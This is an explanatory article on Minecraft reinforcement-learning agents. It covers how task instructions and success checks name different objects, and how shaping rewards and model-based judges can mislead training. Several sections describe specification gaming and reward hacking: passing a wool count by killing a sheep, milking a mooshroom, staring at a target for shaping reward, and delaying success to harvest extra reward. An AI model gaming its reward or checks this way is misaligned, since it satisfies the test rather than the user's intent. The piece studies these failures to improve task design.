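# When the object an instruction names is not the item that counts as success

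## What is the gap between the named object and the item that counts as success?

Researchers who train a software agent to follow instructions have to write both an instruction and a test of whether the agent has carried it out for every task. The instruction and the test can refer to different things. In the video game Minecraft, an agent told to "milk a cow" must walk up to a cow, but the test checks whether the items it carries include a bucket of milk. The agent learns from the test, so it may not learn to follow the instruction closely. This matters in practice because users will give the agent instructions, not tests.

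Minecraft suits the study of this problem because the game sets no fixed goal and keeps no score. Players roam a world of blocks, gather materials, make tools, and keep or kill animals. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned the game into a research simulator with thousands of tasks, each described in plain English. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) used that simulator to train agents with CLIP-guided Object-grounded Policy Learning (COPL).

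In their version of the cow task, the agent starts on a grassy plain with an empty bucket, and a cow, a sheep and a pig appear nearby. It has 200 steps, and it receives a reward of 100 if an item the game calls `milk_bucket` enters its inventory. If it acquires the item for another instruction in the training set, such as wool, it receives nothing and the attempt ends.

### The task as the agent meets it

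The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, in this case Minecraft. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a repeating loop in which the agent receives a state from the environment, selects an action, and then receives a reward and a new state. A complete run of these repeated steps is an episode, which here means one attempt at the cow.

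The state is everything that is true of the game at a given moment, and the observation is the part the agent receives, which is seldom all of it. In Jiang and Lu's experiments, the observation consists of a colour image of 160 by 256 pixels from the agent's own viewpoint, its compass heading, its position, the types of the 27 blocks immediately around it, and a number for the kind of landscape it is in. The simulator can also supply the inventory, but the agent doesn't receive it. So the success check reads the inventory directly, while the agent has only the reward and whatever it can see of the bucket on its screen.

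At every step the agent picks one of twelve movement options (walk in one of four directions, jump, sneak, sprint, turn the view up, down, left or right by 30 degrees, or stay put) and chooses whether to "attack" with the item in its hand, "use" it, or do nothing with it. To milk a cow, the agent approaches it, lines up the crosshair with it and chooses "use". None of these actions is specific to cows or milk, and the same "use" aimed at a river fills the bucket with water.

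The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given states, so that in each situation every available action has some chance of being the one the agent takes. At the beginning those chances are close to arbitrary. The agent does not know which actions pay, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) puts the starting point, and has to explore to find out. Training then shifts the policy toward whatever raises the expected value of the discounted return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

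$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that Jiang and Lu set to 0.99. At that value, a reward of 100 is worth about 61 at the start of the episode if it arrives after 50 steps and about 13 if it arrives after 200, so an agent does better by milking promptly.

The sum contains only rewards, so the word "cow" can influence what the agent does only through the policy. Researchers therefore use a policy conditioned on an instruction, which takes an encoding of the instruction as input alongside the observation, so that the same agent can behave differently under different instructions. The usual encoding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the sentence. COPL instead uses GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to pick out of the sentence the object that the agent has to interact with. A second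 model, trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts, then marks where in the image that object probably is, and the policy receives the resulting map instead of the sentence.

Jiang and Lu trained one such policy on four instructions in what they call the harvest domain, "milk a cow", "shear a sheep", "harvest a flower" and "harvest leaves". Each episode uses one of the four, chosen at random, and each instruction has its own starting conditions. The agent starts with a bucket for the cow, with shears on a plain for the sheep, with shears in a flower forest for the leaves, and with empty hands for the flower. This limits what the training can teach about language, because an agent that ignored the instruction could in principle work out its task from the tool in its hand and the landscape around it.

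### How a task gets its words and its test

MineDojo (the simulator's name) divides its tasks into programmatic ones, which code can score from the true state of the game, and creative ones such as building a haunted house, for which nobody has written a success test. The suite has 1,581 programmatic tasks, according to MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite*, the part of its documentation that describes them. Fan and colleagues define each programmatic task as a bundle of five parts,

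$$T = (G, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{I}, f_S, f_R)$$

and the simulator's MineDojo documentation has a milk task, with the ID `harvest_milk`, that shows what goes into the first two:

- $G$ is the goal text, an English description of what the agent should achieve. For `harvest_milk` it is "obtain milk from a cow".
- $\mathcal{G}$ is the guidance, a set of hints in English. For `harvest_milk` there are two: find a cow, then right-click it with an empty bucket. Fan and colleagues had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write guidance for a subset of the tasks, and did not feed it to their own agents.
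- $\mathcal{I}$ stands for the initial conditions, such as what the agent carries, the terrain and the weather.
- $f_S$ is the success function. It takes the current state of the world and returns 1 for success or 0 for anything else.
- $f_R$ is an optional dense reward, a function that can return a number at any step instead of only at the end. Few tasks have one, because writing a good one by hand is expensive.

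For harvest tasks, the MineDojo code builds the success function from an inventory check that uses only an item's name and quantity, regardless of where the item came from. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a player can also get a milk bucket by using a bucket on a mooshroom, a mushroom-covered relative of the cow, so the check alone cannot establish that anyone milked a cow. This makes no difference on a plain with only a cow, a sheep and a pig. If a mooshroom were also there, an agent could pass the test by milking it instead of the cow named in the instruction. People call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, meaning that it satisfies the literal specification without achieving the outcome its designer intended.

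Fan and colleagues used the cow task too, with the prompt "milk a cow", the same empty bucket and the same three kinds of animal. For one of their comparisons they wrote a dense reward by hand:

$$r_t = 10 \cdot \max(d_{\min,t-1} - d_{\min,t},\, 0) + 200 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{milk collected})$$

The symbol $d_{\min,t}$ is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has achieved so far in the episode. The first term rewards the agent each time it gets closer to the cow than it has been before, and gives no reward for retreating and coming back. This is a shaping reward, which is extra reward for apparent progress. The second term gives a reward of 200 for the milk. The formula therefore has separate terms for the animal that the agent must reach and the item that it must end up with.

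The five-part definition does not require the goal text $G$ and the success function $f_S$ to mention the same object. MineDojo's source code stores them separately. It loads the prompts and guidance from one file and the task specifications, including the settings for the success check, from another, then joins the two by task ID. The specification entries have their own prompts, which the program deletes and replaces with those from the prompt file. The program checks each file for duplicate task names when loading it, but does not compare the nouns in a prompt with the item in the corresponding specification, so it is up to whoever writes the entries to make them agree.

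Anyone who builds a new task can make the same separation. MineDojo's *Task Customization* page explains how to set the target item, the quantity, the reward for each item, the nearby animals and the starting inventory, each through its own argument. A designer can therefore ask for milk with either cows or pigs nearby, and the success check will be the same.

MineDojo's default prompt for a custom harvest task is an exception, because the code fills it in from the target item, on the pattern "Harvest {targets}." With one `milk_bucket` as the target, the prompt is "Harvest 1 milk bucket," which matches the success test exactly. But the agent has no milk bucket to walk to. In the cow definition that Microsoft publishes for Minecraft's Bedrock Edition (a different edition from the one MineDojo runs), interacting with a cow while holding an empty bucket turns that bucket into another item. The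 milk bucket doesn't exist until then, so the prompt names the item that counts as success but mentions neither the cow that the agent must approach nor the empty bucket it must hold.

### Three roles where COPL has two

In the appendix that describes their harvest domain, Jiang and Lu warn that the "target item", which completes a task, can differ from the "target object", which the agent has to walk up to. Their example is "milk a cow", where the target item is a `milk_bucket` and the target object is a cow. They mention this in passing to clarify the set-up and do not present it as a defect of the tasks.

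Two terms are enough for the paper's instructions but not for every instruction. A footnote to the table of harvest tasks gives a second, slightly different definition of the target object, as the one "specified in the instruction". In all four training instructions, including "milk a cow" and "shear a sheep", the object the agent must approach is also the one the instruction mentions, so the difference between the definitions did not affect the experiment. The two objects differ in an instruction like "harvest wool", which mentions wool but requires the agent to find a sheep.

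It helps to keep three roles separate. The named object is what the instruction's noun refers to. The approach object is what the agent must go to and act on, which is COPL's "target object" in its first sense. The success item is what the agent must acquire to trigger the reward, which is COPL's "target item".

| Instruction | Named object | Approach object | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
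| "milk a cow" | cow | cow | a `milk_bucket` in the inventory |
| "harvest wool" | wool | sheep | `wool` in the inventory |
| "harvest a flower" | flower | flower | a `red_flower` in the inventory |
| "hunt a cow" | cow | cow | the death of a cow; no item |

In "milk a cow", the gap is between the named object, the cow, and the success item, milk. In "harvest wool", wool is both the named object and the success item, and the gap is between the wool and the object the agent approaches, the sheep. "Shear a sheep" can describe the same task as "harvest wool", with the same sheep, shears and check for wool, but it puts the gap between the named object and the success item. The gap therefore depends on both the instruction and the task.

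A longer instruction can name both the object to act on and the item that counts as success. The goal text of `harvest_milk`, "obtain milk from a cow", mentions both the animal and the milk. One of Fan and colleagues' example wool prompts likewise asks for wool "from a sheep". Such prompts leave less for the agent to infer, though it still has to work out which noun names the thing to walk to.

The flower row is the simplest case because the same kind of thing fills all three roles. The agent walks to a flower, breaks it, and picks up what drops. However, the instruction names a flower and the check accepts only a `red_flower`, so a flower that the game files under another name would fit the instruction but fail the check. This difference in breadth is smaller than the difference between a cow and a bucket, but both arise because the instruction is written in ordinary English and the check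 uses the game's internal names.

Hunting tasks have no success item. The MineDojo code for combat tasks checks the game's record of kills, and Jiang and Lu give their 100 points for killing the right animal, so collecting the meat doesn't affect the score. The guidance can still mention an item. *MCU* (2023), a framework for evaluating agents in Minecraft, reproduces a MineDojo record for hunting a sheep, in which the hints end with the sheep dying and the player getting one to three pieces of mutton. In the table, "hunt a cow" has no gap because the instruction names the animal the agent must approach and kill.

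Different parts of COPL close the two kinds of gap. GPT-4 uses its general knowledge of the game to get from the named object to the approach object before the policy acts. Jiang and Lu ask it which entity a player would need to aim the crosshair at, and it answers sheep for "Harvest wool", cow for "Collect beef", and sheep for "Get mutton as food". When the named object is already the one to approach, GPT-4 returns that object, answering flower for "Harvest a flower" and cow for "Hunt a cow". The agent has to learn the step from the approach object to the success item by trial and error. No part of the policy's input describes the milk bucket as the goal, so the agent must discover that it should "use" the cow from a reward that arrives when the bucket fills.

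An agent can learn to handle a gap between the named object and the success item. One that Fan and colleagues trained on twelve tasks at once milked the cow, a task with such a gap, in 91.5% of its test episodes, but hunted the cow, a task without one, in only 46.8%. The comparison is not a fair test of gaps, since a cow runs away when attacked but not when milked.

A gap comes from how people wrote a task, so it exists before any agent acts. An error is something an agent does, as when some of Jiang and Lu's agents were told to "harvest water" and, with cows nearby, returned with a bucket of milk. Only evidence about their behaviour can show whether the gap misled them or they would have taken the milk anyway.

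## Why do instructions and success checks point at different things?

People write instructions for readers who already know that cows give milk, but they write success checks for programs that can only look things up. A noun that works well in one can be useless in the other, so even careful designers end up with an instruction that names a cow and a check that looks for a bucket of milk.

### The verb decides what goes unsaid

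In "milk a cow", the object of the verb is the source of the product, and no separate noun names the product. "Shear a sheep" has the same form. For the same jobs, the verbs "get", "collect" and "obtain" take the product as their object and make the source optional, so "get milk" is a complete instruction without "from a cow". "Harvest" takes either, since a farmer can harvest wheat or a field.

People fill in what an instruction leaves out without noticing, but they get little help from the grammar. "Pit a cherry" and "milk a cow" have the same structure, and each verb names something that comes out of the object. But a cook pits a cherry to use the cherry, while a farmer milks a cow to get the milk. Someone who knew only the grammar couldn't tell whether to bring back the object or what came out of it. "Shear a sheep" is harder still because the verb doesn't name the product, so the listener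 must already know that it's wool.

Whoever picks the verb therefore picks whether the agent has to work out the source or the product.

An instruction and its success check can also involve the same object but differ on when the task is done, because some verbs require less than the check does. A person who hunts deer all day and comes home with nothing has still hunted deer, but an agent told to "hunt a cow" fails unless the cow dies.

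### Why designers count items

A MineDojo success function checks the state of the game at a single moment. It can check directly whether the agent has a milk bucket, but not whether the agent milked a cow, because milking is an event and the cow looks the same afterward. The function can detect an event only from something the event leaves behind, such as the full bucket after milking or the entry in the game's record of kills after a kill.

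Counting is also exact and takes little computation. The simulator lists the name, quantity, variant and durability of whatever is in each of 36 inventory slots, and the harvest check needs only the names and quantities. The check doesn't require judging what a picture shows, and it gives the same answer every time.

The same check can also serve many tasks. Fan and colleagues wanted harvest tasks for hundreds of materials and objects. They combined target items with starting inventories and world conditions such as terrain, weather and lighting, then dropped impossible combinations, such as growing certain plants in a desert. Because each task starts from an item, a designer can create its check by filling in the item's name and a number. Checks for events would need separate code for milking, shearing, digging and so on.

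Success is hard to check automatically when the simulator stores no convenient fact to test. "Find an ocean" is a simple instruction, and a child could judge whether a player had done it. But Minecraft generates its worlds at random, and the simulator doesn't record where the oceans are. Fan and colleagues considered searching the whole world piece by piece but decided that this would take far too much computation, so they classed the task as creative and used a model to judge it.

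When a language model writes the success checks, they still count items. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) gave a model the source code of Craftax-Classic, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The model invented skills for an agent to learn and wrote a short Python program to check each one. In one example, the check passes if the agent's inventory contains at least one stone pickaxe.

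These programs receive both the previous and current states of the game, so they can test for a change. This matters when the agent already has the item, because a check that only counts items would pass before the agent has done anything. Bornemann and colleagues avoid this problem by not assigning a skill whose success condition is already true. But testing for a change would not show where the item came from, since new milk could still have come from a mooshroom.

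In Fan and colleagues' animal tasks, an attempt fails if the agent doesn't act on the animal named in the prompt, which is a rule about an event. The success term in their reward for the cow task, however, depends only on the milk. The two agree because the cow is the only animal in the scene that gives milk. Counting items can still be a sound substitute for checking an event when that event is the only way to get the item in the scene. The designer has to make sure of this for each scene, because the item count doesn't test it.

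### Sources and products do not pair off

In Minecraft as a whole, few items have only one source. A player can milk a cow with an empty bucket or kill it for beef and sometimes leather. Leather also comes from horses. Players can get wool by shearing a sheep, killing an unshorn one, or crafting four pieces of string into a block of wool.

An agent can't tell from the noun "cow" alone which item to bring back, or from a piece of leather where it came from. The missing information has to come from the verb. This is awkward for COPL, because its policy receives the same kind of map of the cow for "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow", so the tool in the agent's hand is its only hint about which one the user meant.

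"Shear a sheep" shows what happens when a check covers only one end of such a relation. The agent starts on a plain with shears, and the check passes if wool enters its inventory. Shears are a poor weapon, but the agent can still attack with them, and a sheep dies after several hits. The wool then drops on the ground, as it also does when the agent shears the sheep properly, and the agent has to walk over it to pick it up. That makes all four combinations of instruction and check possible:

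| What the agent does | Does this meet "shear a sheep"? | Does this pass a wool count? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the shears on a sheep and picks up the wool | yes | yes |
| Uses the shears on a sheep and leaves the wool on the ground | yes | no |
| Hits a sheep until it dies and picks up the wool | no | yes |
| Crafts wool from string | no | yes |
| Kills a sheep that had no fleece and picks up the mutton | no | no |

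So a check that only counts wool passes an agent that kills the sheep. Fan and colleagues' rule about acting on the right animal wouldn't catch this either, since the agent did act on a sheep. Crafting is less of a worry in these experiments, because neither their agents nor Jiang and Lu's had a crafting action.

An agent with shears has little reason to exploit the loophole by killing the sheep. One well-aimed "use" produces wool at once, whereas killing takes several hits on an animal that runs away, and a later reward is worth less. Training therefore favours shearing even though the check doesn't require it. A high success rate on this task wouldn't show whether the check is correct or has a loophole that the agent had no reason to exploit.

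The incentive reverses when the agent starts without shears. Fan and colleagues describe wool as a harder target when the agent has to make the shears from raw materials and search for a sheep. But if the check only counts wool, the agent doesn't need shears, because it can find a sheep and punch it. That would satisfy both the check and the instruction "harvest wool", but it would fail the instruction "shear a sheep".

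Even a longer prompt can be ambiguous. One of Fan and colleagues' examples is "harvest wool from a sheep with shears and a sheep nearby". The shears could be the tool the agent must use, or part of the starting conditions, like the nearby sheep. Killing the sheep breaks the instruction on the first reading but is allowed on the second.

### Things the agent cannot see until it has them

In Crafter, the game on which Craftax builds, a player gets a sapling by interacting with ordinary grass, which yields one about a tenth of the time. Nothing distinguishes the grass that will yield a sapling from the grass that won't. An agent told to collect a sapling therefore has no sapling to look for, and a model that marks the named object in the image would have nothing correct to mark. The sapling is both the named object and the success item, but the object to approach is grass, which the instruction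 doesn't mention and which covers much of the map.

*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) adds 3,924 English instructions to the game Craftax and keeps their wording separate from the success checks. A person who knew the game's mechanics wrote the checking functions, which cover 12 kinds of task and take parameters such as material and size. For "Place a 2x2 wooden square," the program calls the square-checking function with wood and a side length of 2. GPT-4 wrote the instructions, about five or six for each goal, and the matching function calls, but not the logic of the checks.

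This arrangement lets the checks do more than count. They run at every step of the game, and many examine the map, for example to see whether a stone is directly to the left of a furnace. Some instructions specify an order, such as crafting a sword after gathering two stones. The final inventory can't show which came first, so a check for that has to use the agent's history. It was practical for Volovikova and colleagues to write such checks because 12 functions cover all 496 of their goals.

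An instruction and its success check may not match even when both are tied to the same goal. One of the sample instructions is "Arrange the tables in a square pattern using 9 stone blocks." It isn't clear whether the square should be made of tables or of stone. The checking function for squares takes only one material, so a reader could follow a sensible interpretation and still fail.

The benchmark also shows how much the choice of noun matters. One goal is to place two crafting tables in a line, and the same arrangement of blocks passed the check however the instruction was worded. Agents succeeded 85% of the time when the instruction called the object a "table", 46% when it was a "crafting station" and 33% when it was a "crafting platform". Other words in the instructions changed too, so the noun may not account for the whole drop, but the only thing that became harder was working out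 the required arrangement from the words.

The success rate was 0.00 on tasks involving plants, which start as saplings, compared with 0.90 on tasks involving trees. The sapling's invisibility may not be the cause, since success rates were almost as low for coal and iron, which are visible (0.01 and 0.02). Volovikova and colleagues attribute these low scores to the need to search for particular objects and use the right tools. That explanation fits coal and iron better than saplings, which need no tool and come from a very common kind of ground. The plant tasks may have been hard for other reasons, such as the time a plant takes to ripen if the agent has to eat it, so the figures can't isolate the effect of not seeing the object.

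### When a model does the checking

A designer can avoid choosing an item by giving a model the instruction and a video of the agent, then asking whether the agent followed the instruction. This check uses the same words as the instruction, but it is less exact than a count.

Fan and colleagues used a model called MineCLIP to judge success on "find an ocean" and three other tasks without coded checks. They had trained MineCLIP to score how well a clip of Minecraft video matches a sentence, and they also used its scores to train agents. To judge an attempt, they counted it as a success if its average score was above a cut-off. To test the judge, they had people label 100 successes and 100 failures for each task and computed the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect judge and falls when the judge misses successes or accepts failures. MineCLIP scored between 97 and 100 on the four tasks. On a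 separate set of videos of more complicated activities, the same version of the model scored 96 for riding a minecart but only 64 for building a house.

Such judges are even more necessary for robots, because a real kitchen has no inventory to query. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 2,831 robot videos. Each model received a task description and a video, then rated the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A human annotator had confirmed the correct rating for every video. The best model, which Lee and colleagues had trained for this purpose, was off by 0.67 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's robotics model, was off by 0.91. Both are 2025-era systems, and newer general models may well do better.

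Three of Gemini's mistakes illustrate this kind of error. In one video, the robot was supposed to pull out a drawer but missed the handle, and the drawer stayed shut. Gemini gave it 5 out of 5, a false positive. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but Gemini gave it only 2, a false negative. In the third, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The monkey was still hovering above the towel when the video ended, but Gemini again gave it 5.

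When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the first video, it correctly identified the box, its handle and the cans in the background. But it got the event wrong, describing the gripper closing on the handle and dragging the box, neither of which the video clearly showed. Lee and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show how common each kind of error is. But they suggest that an event can be as hard for a model to recognise from pixels as for a programmer to detect in code.

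Errors like these affect what a robot learns. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on the monkey and drawer tasks with three different sources of reward, then ran 20 trials of each result:

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

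The robot, the training method and the number of training steps were the same in each case. With only 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% means little, but the difference between 10% and 75% is too large to attribute to chance.

A model can also judge badly because the instruction has too little effect on its score. Most collections of robot videos consist of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them can do well by approving any competent movement. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by keeping a video and changing its instruction. If a robot had put a pepper in a pot, for example, they might pair the video with an instruction to clean the pot, for which the right score is 1. They also cut some videos short, before the task was finished. When they removed both kinds of example, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. When they removed only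 the shortened videos, it rose to 1.08, which suggests that the changed instructions accounted for much of the improvement.

Even when a model does the checking, someone still has to decide how broadly to read a noun, as with MineDojo's `red_flower`. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini screen their training examples, they told it to accept "towel" for "cloth" if the colour and position matched, but to reject "sandwich slice" as a name for a piece of toy cheese.

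Human judges can leave out part of an instruction too. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on five kinds of task and defined success for most of them by how things look at the end. For the instruction "erase all marks using a tissue", the criterion is that no clearly visible marks remain on the whiteboard. A robot that rubbed the marks off with its gripper would meet the criterion without using the tissue. As in the example of the sheep and the shears, the outcome is easy to verify, and the check leaves out the method.

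Guo and colleagues needed an automatic judge because they trained the robot partly on imagined attempts. A learned simulator generated 500 videos per task in each of two rounds, and a vision-language model picked out the successes for the robot to imitate. To see how reliable the judge was, they labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared their labels with its direct yes-or-no answers:

| | Model answered "success" | Model answered "failure" |
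|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 15 | 7 |
| Actual failure | 8 | 10 |

The model was right about 25 of the 40 attempts. It accepted 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the 23 it approved were bad examples to learn from.

Guo and colleagues addressed this by using the probability that the language model assigned to "yes" as its next word. They counted an attempt as successful only if that probability was above 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced false positives. A higher threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, however, so it can't recover successes that the model had missed and may lose more of them. Losing some successes was acceptable for Guo and colleagues, who could easily generate more videos and whose robot would imitate every failure that the model wrongly accepted. It is a bigger problem when each attempt takes time on a real robot and the model's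 output is the only reward, because the robot doesn't learn from successes that the model rejects.

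## How can a reward for approaching the named object mislead the agent?

If the only reward comes when milk enters the inventory, the agent has to find a cow, face it and choose "use" by chance before any action looks better than another. So designers often add a shaping reward for getting closer to the cow. This can help a great deal, but it also gives the agent something besides the milk to maximise.

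### What the extra reward buys

Fan and colleagues compared agents trained with and without shaping. Agents rewarded only for success milked a cow in 0.0% of test episodes. Adding the hand-written distance reward raised this to 62.8%, and adding scores from MineCLIP, their video-scoring model, instead raised it to 64.5%. Each figure is the average of three training runs. The last two have spreads of about 40 percentage points, so results must have varied widely between runs. The difference between the two kinds of shaping is therefore meaningless, but both did much better than no shaping.

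The distance reward raised the success rate for shearing a sheep from 0.0% to 52.3%, and for hunting a cow from 0.3% to 48.3%. The exception was fighting a spider, at which agents succeeded 47.8% of the time without any shaping. Spiders attack the player, so the agent may not have had to look for one, although zombies also attack and agents without shaping succeeded at fighting them only 8.8% of the time.

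Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give an idealised explanation of why intermediate rewards speed up learning. With no reward to guide it, training changes the policy more or less at random. The expected time for a random walk to cover a distance $D$ grows with $D^2$. If intermediate rewards divide that distance into $k$ equal stages, the total time grows with

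$$k \cdot \left(\frac{D}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{k}$$

so four equal stages would take a quarter of the time. Real tasks don't divide so neatly. The argument also assumes that the agent gets each intermediate reward only for completing that stage, and most of Huang and colleagues' paper is about what happens when it doesn't.

### Three ways to reward an approach

The distance reward is the simplest. The agent gets 10 points for each unit of distance by which it beats its closest approach so far, and 200 for the milk. Since the closest approach $d_{\min}$ can only shrink, the rewards for approaching add up to a fixed amount (before discounting):

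$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 10 \cdot \max(d_{\min,t-1} - d_{\min,t},\, 0) = 10\,(d_{\min,0} - d_{\min,T})$$

If the cow starts 8 blocks away, the agent can collect at most 80 points by approaching it, however long it spends doing so. Once it is next to the cow, the only reward left is for getting the milk.

Even this reward can slightly change what the agent does, though the agent still milks the cow. If the agent could already milk the cow from two blocks away, walking right up to it first would earn up to 20 more points. At a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay in getting the 200 points for milk reduces their value by about 2 points, so the walk is worthwhile if it takes fewer than about ten steps.

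For hunting, Fan and colleagues reset the closest approach every time the agent hits the cow, because the cow runs away and the agent has to chase it. They also give 5 points for each valid hit. The agent can earn the approach reward again after each hit, but the cow can only take so many hits before it dies.

The drawback is that this method needs the true distance, which Fan and colleagues took from a simulated range sensor. A player looking at the screen doesn't have that information, and neither does a robot without a suitable sensor. Someone also has to write a formula for each task.

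MineCLIP avoids both problems by scoring what is on the screen. Fan and colleagues trained it on 640,000 pairs of short Minecraft clips and the words that people spoke over them. During the agent's training, MineCLIP receives the latest 16 frames along with the instruction and some alternatives, such as "hunt a cow" and "shear a sheep". It outputs $P_{G,t}$, the probability that the correct instruction is the one that matches the clip. The reward is

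$$r_t = \max\left(P_{G,t} - \frac{1}{N_T},\, 0\right)$$

where $N_T$ is the number of prompts. With four prompts, random guessing would give each a probability of 0.25, so a score of 0.70 earns the agent 0.45 and a score below 0.25 earns nothing. Without this subtraction, agents milked the cow in only 8.6% of episodes. One possible reason is that they then received some reward at every step, whatever they were looking at.

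This formula doesn't include distance or the cow's position. MineCLIP also scores the clip against the whole sentence, so footage of a cow can match "milk a cow" quite well before the agent has milked it.

Jiang and Lu designed the third reward, which they call the focal reward, to fix the missing distance. It builds on the kind of map that the COPL policy receives in place of the sentence. A modified MineCLIP makes the map by dividing the image into patches and giving each one a 1 if it probably shows a cow and a 0 otherwise. The focal reward is the average over all patches of this map, $m^c_t$, multiplied patch by patch by a second map, $m^k$, that gives more weight to the centre of the view:

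$$r^f_t = \operatorname{mean}(m^c_t \circ m^k)$$

$$m^k = e^{-(u^2 + v^2)/2}$$

Here $u$ is how far a patch lies above or below the centre of the image, measured in thirds of the image's height, and $v$ is how far it lies to the left or right, in thirds of the width. The weight is 1 at the centre and about 0.1 in the corners. So the reward goes up when the cow looks bigger, which usually means that it is closer, and when it is nearer the crosshair. The agent's total reward at each step is the success reward plus 5 times the focal reward:

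$$r_t = r^{env}_t + 5\,r^f_t$$

The weighting toward the centre matters when there is more than one cow. Jiang and Lu doubled the number of animals and trained agents to hunt a cow with and without the weighting. The success rate was 67.0% with it and 14.5% without it. They attribute the difference to agents without the weighting getting more reward for keeping both cows in view than for walking up to one.

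### Looking at the cow instead of approaching it

Jiang and Lu report that agents trained with MineCLIP's scores tend to "stare at" an animal from a distance. They illustrate the cause with three frames from one attempt at milking a cow. As the agent approaches, the focal reward rises from 0.029 to 0.046 and then 0.071. MineCLIP's score drops from 0.856 to 0.574 and then rises slightly to 0.600, so on these numbers the agent would have received a higher MineCLIP score by staying where it was.

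To test this on more than three frames, they sampled 10,000 steps for each of four animals and calculated the rank correlation between each reward and the true distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that the reward always goes up when the distance goes down, and 0 would mean no consistent relation. The table also gives the success rates of agents that they trained separately to hunt each animal:

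| Animal | Correlation, MineCLIP | Correlation, focal | Hunting, success reward only | Hunting, with MineCLIP | Hunting, with focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | −0.374 | −0.704 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 71.3% |
| Sheep | −0.585 | −0.701 | 2.5% | 5.3% | 68.8% |
| Pig | −0.460 | −0.761 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 58.3% |
| Chicken | −0.544 | −0.835 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 29.5% |

In Jiang and Lu's figures, the MineCLIP reward tends to rise as the agent gets closer to the animal, though less reliably than the focal reward, so they overstate the case when they call it "uncorrelated" with distance. They also treated an animal that was out of view as infinitely far away. Part of each correlation may therefore come from whether the agent could see the animal, which is little evidence of whether the reward would draw the agent closer.

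A reward that tracks distance better generally produces better hunters, but the chicken is an exception. With the focal reward, it has the strongest correlation between reward and distance but the lowest success rate. Jiang and Lu point out that a chicken is small and hard to aim at, and getting closer doesn't solve that.

The very low hunting rates for MineCLIP are harder to interpret, because Fan and colleagues got 83.5% on hunting a cow with the same model. Their training method also had the agent imitate its own best attempts and discouraged it from switching rapidly between actions. Jiang and Lu left out both additions. Rapid switching makes the footage jerky and unlike the human gameplay that MineCLIP learned from, and Fan and colleagues say this makes the scores much less reliable. So the staring may come partly from how Jiang and Lu trained their agents, and their results don't show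 that MineCLIP can't teach hunting.

However, Fan and colleagues did themselves see agents stare when the goal was stationary. Agents trained on raw scores to find a portal looked at it without going any closer.

Jiang and Lu found a similar pattern with "dig a hole". An agent trained on MineCLIP's scores tended to dig out one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. An agent trained on the focal reward, with "hole" as the object, stood in the hole and kept digging down. Jiang and Lu note that both agents dug a hole, but someone who wanted a deep one would prefer the second agent's.

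The problem comes from rewarding the agent for what it sees rather than for what it does, so it can arise even when the named object is also the success item. Jiang and Lu give staring as an obstacle to learning tasks of this kind, such as "hunt a cow". When the two differ, the problem could get worse if the designer bases the shaping reward on the wrong noun. For "harvest wool", a focal reward for wool would draw the agent toward any wool block in view instead of the sheep. COPL avoids this by having GPT-4 name the sheep first.

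### When waiting is worth more than milking

The focal reward also has no fixed total, because an agent standing in front of a cow receives it at every step while the cow stays in view. We can calculate from Jiang and Lu's settings when waiting there would be better than milking, but nobody has reported seeing an agent wait instead of milking.

Suppose that the agent is in position to milk the cow, that its focal reward averages $f$ per step, and that success ends the episode. Milking now is worth 100. Waiting one step and then milking is worth

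$$5f + 0.99 \times 100 = 5f + 99$$

Waiting is therefore better if $5f$ is more than 1, which means that $f$ is more than 0.2. If it is still above 0.2 at the next step, the same comparison applies and the agent should wait again. Waiting forever gives the same threshold, since an endless series of focal rewards is worth $5f/(1-\gamma)$, or $500f$, and this is more than 100 when

$$f > \frac{100(1-\gamma)}{5} = 0.2$$

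The focal reward can in principle reach the threshold. If the cow filled the whole view, $f$ would equal the average of the centre weights, which is about 0.52. A centred cow covering half the view's height and half its width would give about 0.21, just over the threshold.

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, which raises the threshold for an agent that never milks the cow to about 0.23. But the agent does better by waiting until the last step to milk the cow. This beats milking at once whenever $f$ is above 0.2, and the episode still counts as a success, so the success rate alone would not show that the agent had spent most of the episode looking at the cow.

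This applies to the milk task only if success ends the episode. Jiang and Lu state that acquiring the wrong item ends it, but they don't say whether acquiring the right one does. If the episode continued after success, the agent could milk the cow at once and keep collecting the focal reward, so the conflict would disappear. In their hunting tests, any kill ends the episode, including a correct one.

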